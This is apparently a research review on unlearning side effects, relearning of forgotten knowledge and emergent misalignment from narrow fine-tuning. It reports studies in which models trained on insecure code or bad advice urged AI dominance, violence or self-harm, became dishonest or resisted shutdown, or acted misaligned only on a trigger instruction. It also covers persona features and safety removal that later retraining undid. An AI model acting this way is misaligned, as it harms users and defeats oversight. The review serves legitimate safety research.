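Crowd workers were asked which of two topics was closer to a seed. Their answers matched this ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was in the top 10 and the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The curve can therefore separate near subjects from distant ones, but differences between rank 300 and rank 800 mean little.

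Rinberg and colleagues tested public copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct that had been made to forget the WMDP-Bio material by eight methods. The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. After unlearning, accuracy generally fell most on the closest topics and recovered with distance, although it was still somewhat reduced past rank 50. The exceptions were GradDiff, which minimises a loss like the one above, and TAR, which also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. Both cut accuracy by more than 25% near the target and kept it well below the original at all distances.

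Rinberg and colleagues plot the accuracy losses on distant topics without stating their size, and their descriptions of these losses are inconsistent. In the abstract, they report non-trivial drops on increasingly distant topics for all eight methods. In the appendix, they report that accuracy on distant topics stayed near the original for RR and PB&J, which redirect or delete activations linked to the target.

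The curves give some support to the evidential version of the inference, because models usually lost less on unrelated subjects than on related ones. With some methods, however, a subject's distance from the target did little to limit the damage. Part of the difference between methods comes from their strength, since those that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to do more damage far from it.

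The base model seemed to matter less. ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, produced nearly identical curves in Llama and three other models, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curve depends on the method rather than the model. However, most of the evidence comes from ELM, so this may not hold for methods with larger side effects.

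The benchmark probably exaggerates the damage to distant subjects, because it measures each distance from a single seed, although unlearning targeted all the seeds' subjects together. An article can rank 600th for influenza and third for anthrax, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. The average question appears at nearly eight distances, so some of the damage at rank 600 is damage to close neighbours of other seeds. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this.

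The answer key is also uneven, with C correct for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%. If unlearning reduced a model to guessing, its accuracy would depend heavily on which letter it chose most often. Rinberg and colleagues say the imbalance does not affect comparisons between models, but that is true only if unlearning does not change the model's bias toward particular letters.

### How large is the damage to distant subjects?

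In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how unlearning affects distant subjects. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 well-separated groups by their text embeddings and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same group and on passages from the other nine groups. The passages from the other nine groups were distant from the whole forget set, which avoids the problem of multiple seeds.

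With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.42 times on passages about other subjects. The same order held, on average, for all three methods and both models tested. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. By that measure, passages about other subjects lost only 0.7 points less than those about the same subject.

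Gradient ascent has no retain term, so this is close to a worst case. Two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity by only 5 to 65% on the forget set, and by less elsewhere. They may have done less damage to the other subjects partly because they also removed less of the target. Results differed more between methods than between base models, though gradient ascent did multiply perplexity on the forget set by 12.85 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5.20 in Llama.

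### Searching for what went missing

Averages over broad groups can still miss severe losses on particular questions. Ko and colleagues chose four unlearning methods known to preserve scores on standard benchmarks, then looked for such "knowledge holes" in the resulting models. A valid question counted as a hole if the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly, and the forget set contained no information that would answer it.

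They searched in two ways. To find nearby holes, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. The keyword "mix", for instance, could lead to a question about cooking. As many as 75.2% of the answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. Since the language model wrote the questions without reference to any particular unlearned model, this is fair evidence of widespread damage around the target's vocabulary.

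To find failures on unrelated subjects, Ko and colleagues trained another model to write questions and rewarded it when the unlearned model answered badly. The unlearned model's answers got the lowest score on up to 98.7% of the resulting questions. That figure is almost no guide to how common such failures are, because the researchers kept only questions that had already produced gibberish during the search. But it does show that a model can keep its benchmark scores and still fail on many ordinary questions far from the forgotten subject.

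When Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the model began to fail other questions. Restoring the lost answers also tended to bring back some of the harmful ones. Protecting more subjects therefore does not guarantee that unlearning will leave the remaining ones intact.

Forgetting can also spread in ways that don't match the relations people would consider important. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that removing some personal data affected other personal data, but that the effect did not follow explicit links such as social networks.

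### When close neighbours survive

Unlearning can also fail to extend to closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues found that models that seemed to have forgotten the original WMDP-Bio questions were much more accurate on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics, a gap they call "the bomb next door". This suggests that unlearning often suppresses answers to particular questions and leaves most of the surrounding subject in place. If so, the fact that two topics are related in meaning is not good evidence that they share mechanisms either.

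They suggest that the methods suppress surface forms of the questions without changing the underlying concepts. Some of the neighbours also shared only a word with the target. The article closest to "Agent Orange", a herbicide used in war, was about an album of the same name.

Question difficulty could also explain some of the gap. The WMDP-Bio questions are specialised, while a language model wrote the others from facts in encyclopedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues used crowd workers to check that the quality of the generated questions did not decline with distance, but this check did not compare the generated questions with the WMDP-Bio ones. The gap was also considerably smaller when they plotted accuracy against embedding similarity instead of rank, because the top-ranked article for a seed is not always very similar to it.

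### Forgotten knowledge can return

If unlearning only suppresses a subject, later training might undo the suppression. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, an early account of how this could happen, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning seldom deletes an ability. More often it adds a *wrapper*, a small change to how the model uses an ability that is still intact.

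Researchers trained a small network mostly to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. The fine-tuning data always had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with small steps, it no longer gave the number of a's when asked. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and made the network worse at the new task, as one would expect if those neurons were the wrapper around the original counting ability.

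Jain and colleagues then tested small language models that wrote children's stories. One model had learned to write plot twists and was then fine-tuned to avoid them, which reduced the share of its stories with a twist to 12%. A control model trained without twists also produced them in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the share rose to 56% in the first model and 31% in the control. Because both started at 12%, the first model's faster gain is evidence that its ability to write twists had survived the fine-tuning.

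In some of the counting experiments, however, larger training steps changed the underlying computation. The network in these tests relearned the ability it had lost, but Jain and colleagues also warned that training on a "superficially unrelated" task might accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper.

Later work on unlearning supports that warning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers made a model forget exam questions about business, and training on other subjects, such as chemistry, brought the answers back. This is an off-target effect on the forgetting itself. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on chemistry and assumes that the business answers will stay forgotten is relying on the three-step inference.

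Researchers disagree about which kinds of later training reverse unlearning most. *BLUR* (2025) reports that all the harmless datasets it tested partly reversed unlearning, and that those overlapping more with the forgotten material reversed it more. Yoon and colleagues noticed that these datasets differed in size, so the larger ones also gave the model more training. When they equalised the amount of training and took the best result during each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

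The score in that test measured how closely an answer's wording matched the original model's, so filler text might raise it by restoring normal phrasing but no facts. In their next experiment, Yoon and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting an answer only if it contained a forgotten name in full.

The names belonged to invented authors, so the model could know them only from its training. Yoon and colleagues made the model forget 10 of the 200 authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless datasets. One had other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. Training on the similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, it restored names after a few updates, while training on the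 other questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though such questions can contain the name itself.

Their explanation is that the forgotten answers all followed a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed the template more than the names. Training on other authors restored the template, and the forgotten names came back with it. The gradients from the forgotten questions were also much closer to those from similarly worded questions than to those from questions on the same subject.

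Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The model then suppressed names and templates about equally, and after enough unlearning, the names no longer returned. The average score on authors the model was meant to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Questions about those authors shared templates with the original forget set, so sentence form may also have caused some of the earlier collateral damage.

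*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests that retrain a model may themselves teach it the missing information, and that their results depend on the format of the data. The first problem has little bearing on the experiment with similarly worded questions, since the names of other authors cannot teach a model the forgotten ones. But Yoon and colleagues also found that format matters, so a model's resistance to one kind of later training doesn't show that it would resist others.

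Recent work using other methods has found similar problems. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the knowledge in the model's hidden activations. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) extends the study of harmless retraining to models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It also cites work in which training image generators on separate concepts brought back an erased one.

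Weakening a model's refusals on one subject can similarly weaken them on another. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) weakened a Mistral model's refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test of religious bias also fell, from 96.5% to 39.5%.

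## How far does training on one narrow subject spread?

When weaker refusals on unsafe requests lead to weaker refusals on religion, both changes at least involve refusal. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects with no visible link to the training data. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. It is the best-known challenge to the inference that subjects with unrelated meanings have independent mechanisms.

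### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on ordinary requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws.

The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press summary (2026). The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it said that humans should be subservient to AI. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to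 make money quickly. Nature Asia also reports the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The selected set has eight short, open-ended questions. For example, the user says they are bored, wants to make money quickly, or asks about gender roles or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

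*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the full test, which also includes tests of lying and versions of the eight questions that ask for answers in a data format or a code template. The test has another 48 questions, which Betley and colleagues registered in advance, on creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate on those 48 questions was 6%. Betley and colleagues had picked the other eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so the 6% is the better estimate of how far the misalignment spread.

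Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, comparing a copy fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code. This comparison matters because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. The insecure-code copy did worse on all six of their tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 13.4 on a new test of 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as violence, power and bias.

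One of these sentences is about being betrayed by a trusted person. After training on secure code, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with the friendship ending, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

### The same code, requested for teaching

One possible explanation is that insecure code and hostile answers share mechanisms, so learning to write the first makes the second more likely. Betley and colleagues tested this with a control dataset in which the answers contained the same vulnerable code, but the user requested it for an educational purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), that framing removed most of the effect.

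Both versions of the model trained on the same code, so the code alone cannot be the cause. In one dataset the model sabotaged a user who had asked for working code, while in the other it helped a user who wanted flawed examples. The two datasets have almost identical subject matter and are equally far in meaning from questions about boredom or gender roles, so semantic distance could not have predicted that one would affect answers to those questions much more than the other.

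The control doesn't always eliminate the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of open models in which the educational version was significantly more misaligned than the original model, though less than the insecure-code version. In the paper's own experiments, the judge's scores did not separate the two versions.

Framing has a similar effect when the model's weights don't change. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful text into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations of how to answer or as a document. When the text was harmful sports advice, human raters found broad misalignment in 26.3% of the model's answers after demonstrations and 1.3% after a document.

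### Political views from economics answers

A developer who inspected the insecure-code data might notice that something was wrong with it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether training on defensible answers could have equally broad effects. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each of three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. One set favoured free markets, one favoured redistribution and one was balanced. All three used dry, academic prose. Keyword filters and a manual review confirmed that the answers stayed on economics.

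They asked each copy about ten other areas, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows the average change from the original GPT-4.1, so a negative number is a shift to the right. The "prompted" columns show the change when the original model had five of the training examples in its prompt, averaged over five random draws.

| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning data, trained | Right-leaning data, prompted | Left-leaning data, trained | Left-leaning data, prompted |
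|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Average of the ten other areas | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues call this *ideological generalisation*. The right-leaning copy's answers moved at least as far on criminal justice and the environment as on economics itself. They also moved on everyday matters such as holidays and food, though the largest shifts were on political topics. Relatedness still made a difference, but through political association rather than a shared subject.

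The balanced copy also moved to the right in all ten areas. It shifted by 0.11 on criminal justice and by 0.02 on cultural taste. So about a third of the right-leaning copy's shift on criminal justice might come from something other than the slant of its answers, perhaps the academic style or the habits of thought in economics.

As a negative control, Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The political scores for these answers barely moved. This rules out a general drift in the scoring, but it is weak evidence that the answers themselves stayed the same, because an answer about jigsaw puzzles can hardly show a political lean. When they trained copies of the model on food safety and scored answers to the same 46 questions for credulity, the scores moved by at least 0.27 in every copy.

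GPT-4.1 itself scored the political answers, so its own political bias could have affected the scores. A second test avoided this by offering two fixed options and counting the letters chosen. Across 159 questions, the right-leaning copy chose the left-wing option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%.

Graham and colleagues also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They scored how closely each copy's answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, with 1 being a perfect match. The original model's score was 0.047 higher for Democrats than for Republicans. This gap fell to 0.008 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.072 after left-leaning training. The shifts are in the same direction as in the other tests, but they are small.

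The result was less clear in Gemma-3-12B, an open model. On the judge's scale, the right-leaning copy moved by −0.04 and the balanced copy by −0.06, so that measure does not show that the right-wing slant spread. The copies did differ on the two-option questions. The original Gemma chose the left-wing option 39% of the time, the balanced copy 32% and the right-leaning copy 21%.

### What prompting does not reveal

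Before changing any weights, a developer could put some of the training examples in a prompt and see how the model's answers change. Graham and colleagues regard this as an easy way to preview the direction of the spread. The table supports this for the left-leaning data, where prompting produced 0.15 of the 0.21 shift. For the right-leaning data, prompting produced almost none of the average shift and moved the answers on criminal justice slightly in the wrong direction. The comparison favored prompting, because the prompt told the model to keep the same values on all topics, not just economics.

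Prompting also failed to reveal emergent misalignment, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the data was harmless. With examples of insecure code in the prompt, the average alignment score on the eight standard questions was 94.2, compared with 87.8 after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

The gap between prompting and training was widest for extreme answers. Graham and colleagues asked the models what they thought about eight topics, such as immigrants or women in leadership, without suggesting any view. The judge rated none of the answers from the original model or the balanced copy as extreme, but it gave that rating to 28% of the right-leaning copy's answers. Rewriting that copy's training answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, with the same content, reduced this to 2%, so the style of the training answers had a large effect on how far their politics spread.

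### Unchanged benchmarks, changed conduct

For their main comparisons, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of GPT-4.1 on economics, music, food safety, workplace policy and food supplements. They tested all 20 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model scored 94.6%, and 19 of the copies scored within one point of that.

One of the 19 models had been trained on 100 conversational answers about music, written from the point of view of a conservative American who preferred country to hip-hop. It scored 95.5% in maths, slightly better than the original model, but gave extreme answers to 51% of the open questions about groups. Its political positions also shifted by −0.30 on criminal justice and −0.31 on the environment. The training answers contained hints of more than musical taste. For example, one that recommended songs for children included an objection to filthy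 lyrics.

A second pair of music datasets had no such clear political association. One praised classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor, and the other celebrated popular music. The copy trained on the classical dataset moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) and slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08). The spread was therefore harder to predict when the data did not fit one political type.

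The food-safety data separates style from content more cleanly. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate answers to 100 questions, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the content. The copy trained on the rewritten answers scored 94.5% in maths, but it more readily accepted doubtful claims about architecture, weather and history. It also responded worse to people in danger. On 40 prompts in which users described delusions or harmful plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

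The copy trained on a third, false version of the food data scored 0.10 for pushing back. It also lost 16.2 points in maths, so general damage may explain part of its behaviour. That explanation is much less plausible for the copy trained on accurate answers in a wellness style.

An unchanged maths score is good evidence that fine-tuning has not damaged a model's general reasoning, but it is little evidence of how the model will treat a person who wants to stop taking insulin. Ordinary business training could also change a model's behaviour in ways that a maths test would miss. Fine-tuning on 50 answers to workplace questions, written as a diversity-minded consultant, moved the model's politics to the left by 0.15 on average, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did, while its maths score rose by 0.3 points.

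Mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of neutral data reduced the spread unevenly. The left-leaning copy kept about half its average shift and still moved in all ten areas. The right-leaning copy kept a significant shift in only two, the environment and science.

Some of the spread followed the words "left" and "right" from their political meanings to their unrelated physical ones. Graham and colleagues asked their models to choose between physical directions, such as left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the copy trained on academic right-leaning answers 49.0%, and the copy trained on academic left-leaning answers 36.1%. Choices between east and west did not change.

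### Outdated bird names

Fine-tuning on harmless facts can also have strange effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names of birds, and the models began to respond as if it were the 19th century. Although bird names are unrelated in subject matter to the date or the state of technology, an outdated name is evidence of when a text was written, so the data carried information about a period as well as about birds.

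In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such cases to find out whether they are isolated. They chose eight target behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, resisting shutdown and acting distressed. Their programs wrote, rewrote or filtered datasets of about 150 questions and answers and fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on each. Two of the methods repeatedly revised the data to strengthen the target behaviour. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still raised their target behaviour when a stronger model judged the results.

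After training on one of these datasets, which consisted of everyday questions with no connection to distress, the model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Ye and colleagues also tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. For the 19th-century persona, the figure was 85%.

These numbers show that surprising side effects are easy to find when someone looks for them, but they don't measure how often ordinary training data has such effects, because the search kept the datasets that produced them. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Some may also have a mundane explanation. In a sample of 64 datasets, 67% made the model more likely to resist shutdown, whatever behaviour they had been built to produce. Ye and colleagues believe this happened because training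 made the model engage with questions it had previously answered with stock disclaimers.

At least one case comes from a commercial model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

### Spread across subjects but not across contexts

Misalignment can spread to many subjects and still appear only in certain contexts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 3% of the training data consisted of harmless facts about Hitler, always with the same formatting instruction. The rest was ordinary data without that instruction. The trained model was broadly misaligned, but only when a question included the instruction.

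The ordinary data might have taught the model to make that distinction. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by leaving the ordinary data out. Every training example gave harmful advice, and every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Saxena asked the model the eight standard questions with and without that instruction. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

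| Training data | Qwen 2.5 14B: without, with | Llama 3.1 8B: without, with | Gemma 3 12B: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.0, 22.8 | 0.2, 13.0 | 1.0, 12.2 |
| Sports advice | 2.5, 25.0 | 1.25, 8.75 | 2.5, 26.25 |
| Financial advice | 16.25, 40.0 | 13.75, 21.25 | 6.25, 32.5 |

Without the tag instruction, models trained on the medical data had given misaligned answers 9.5 to 23.5% of the time. Adding the instruction to the training data therefore confined nearly all of the misalignment to prompts that contained it. A model can keep two kinds of behaviour apart very effectively, but here the separation depended on the format of the request rather than its subject. When prompts used the triggering format, training on harmful medical advice still led to misaligned answers to questions about boredom and world leadership.

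Saxena suggests that financial advice was harder to contain because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge. The choice of questions could also contribute. One of the eight is how to make money quickly, and risky financial advice directly answers it. A model that always gave a misaligned answer to that question and never to the others would score 12.5%.

Rewording the instruction weakened the effect in Qwen but didn't remove it. The rate fell from 21.8% to 11.2% with a close paraphrase and to 10.0% with a vaguer one. In another experiment, the training data told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and a version in which the duck quacked worked at least as well. Saxena concludes that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction. But both paraphrases named the same two tags and all the variations mentioned a duck, so the models could also have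 been responding to shared words.

Tests can miss misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. A developer who asked the medical models only plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong, but adding one sentence to the prompt made them misaligned.

### How much depends on the measurement

Sceptics of emergent misalignment have good grounds to doubt the published rates. The choice of questions alone accounts for the difference between rates of 20% and 6%. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the rate depends heavily on the answer format and changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned.

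*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows that the choice of threshold can change the measured size of an effect without changing its direction. Further training reduced emergent misalignment, and the researchers recalculated the reduction with five different thresholds for the alignment score. At every threshold, at least 96% of 75 training runs improved, but the average improvement ranged from 1.6 percentage points with a threshold of 20 to 6.7 points with a threshold of 40.

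Judge models can be fairly accurate under good conditions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* compared a judge model with people who did not know which condition each answer came from. The judge's labels matched theirs for 85% of the answers that people called misaligned and 99% of the rest. But Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between two judge models, so this accuracy may not carry over to other judges or questions.

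The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two training runs each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

In the seven runs that showed broad misalignment, it usually appeared after the model had learned the task. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had acquired 93% of the insecure-code skill on average, so the skill and the misalignment can be partly separated. But a developer would need to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and the model may still be misaligned to a degree too small to be significant in 720 answers.

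Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models tested worse on the same alignment test, while training on insecure code did so in 28% of runs. Medical advice is closer in meaning to the test's questions about harm and safety, which supports the evidential claim that related subjects are at greater risk. On TruthfulQA, the two kinds of training did damage about equally often, in 58% of models after medical training and about half of the runs after code training.

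Another objection is that superficial features of the data may drive the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. The second seemed to remove it within 40 examples, and the model then stayed aligned through the third stage.

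The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the third stage made the model misaligned again, so the apparent cure had depended on answer length. The original misalignment still occurred, and nothing in the experiment suggests that length caused it. Rao and colleagues also did not find a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so it is unclear how many other results depend on features like length.

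Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark, EMERGE, to deal with several of these problems together. It has 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. For each fine-tuned model, they removed questions about the subject it was trained on, such as requests for malware if it was trained on insecure code. They measured capability, coherence and refusals separately, and two judge models from different companies scored every answer.

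They then fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same requests with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so the effect must come from the answers rather than from the subject of the requests or fine-tuning in general. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences between combinations are unreliable.

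These checks support the existence of emergent misalignment. Different groups have reproduced it using secure-code and matched harmless controls, and human raters agree with the judges on most answers. This refutes the strict version of the inference, unless sabotaging a user's code counts as related to recommending violence. The headline rates are not general estimates of risk, because they depend on the questions, the threshold and the model. The two-option test shows that a biased judge can't fully explain ideological generalisation, but most of the evidence for it comes from copies of GPT-4.1.

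A single rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same score on the eight standard questions could differ substantially in which of the eight behaviours had become worse.

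## Were the affected subjects unrelated from the model's point of view?

Someone who wants to defend the inference can accept the experiments on emergent misalignment but object that insecure code and cruelty were related all along from the model's point of view. In ordinary text, a speaker who secretly sabotages the person they are helping is probably more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. A model trained to predict text can lower its error by representing what kind of speaker is talking. Fine-tuning on sabotage could then strengthen its representation of a kind of speaker who also recommends violence. On this view, people should have judged relatedness by speaker rather than by subject, so step 1 of the inference was false and these cases are not evidence against steps 2 and 3.

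### Features for types of speaker

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such representations in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, maths and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on each subject produced broad misalignment. For example, when a user needed money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

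To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pre-training text, the text a model learns from before fine-tuning. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

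The most powerful of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by having it play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. A *persona feature* is a direction in activations that corresponds to a type of speaker or character and affects behaviour across subjects. Adding this one made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

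Their explanation is that the model learned many personas in pre-training, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes wrong car advice more likely, which lowers the error on the fine-tuning data, but the persona also affects answers about money. Reinforcement learning experiments fit this account. OpenAI o3-mini received only a score for each answer, with no bad answers to imitate, and still became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had something that made the broad behaviour easy to learn.

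A single evil character doesn't fully explain the results, though. Several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Different fine-tuning datasets also activated different mixtures of the ten features.

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After only about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. By the end of this further training, however, the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Training on a different subject can therefore reduce the broad misalignment while leaving more of the insecure coding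 than training on secure code does.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked at the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active where the assistant's answer begins, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. This could explain why training on health advice repaired a model that training on code had misaligned, since ordinary good answers on any subject might restore the assistant persona. Weakening many of the features in this group did little to misalign the original model, so losing the assistant persona may not be enough on its own to cause misalignment.

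Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They chose 25 to 39 features per model, mainly ones with labels suggesting things like manipulation or mockery, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when added. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment. But a feature's rank by how much fine-tuning had raised it did not correlate with how much misalignment it caused when added. Steering can show that a feature is able to cause misalignment, but it can't show that fine-tuning worked through that feature.

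### Holding the features still

Blocking a feature during fine-tuning is a more direct test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first used steering to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment and repair it. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

L = L_task + λ · average of [ Σ ReLU(z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ ReLU(z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

Here z_k is the activation of feature k in the model during training, and z_k⁰ is its activation in an unchanged copy. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. The ReLU makes the penalty one-sided, so if a feature in the first group has an activation of 2 in the unchanged copy, a rise to 3 adds 1 to the sum and a fall to 1 adds nothing. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

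Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger penalty cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

Holding the 20 features still also reduced misalignment outside finance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a penalty to do this while training on bad advice or insecure code in six subjects. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, the rate of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the model gave the bad answers it was being taught 4.14% less often. The largest reduction in misalignment in this series was about 95%. Penalising random features did not have this effect. These results are good evidence that bad advice on different subjects causes broader misalignment through a common part of the model, and that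 training can largely prevent this while the model still learns the narrow task.

Misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after the blocked one. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again. A new search at that layer found other features that could cause it, so the 20 features were the easiest route for the spread but not the only one.

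These searches all started from a model already known to be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf, avoids this weakness by studying Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning that would misalign it. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, so the difference in activations came from the description. The subspaces found this way for code, medicine, finance and sports overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

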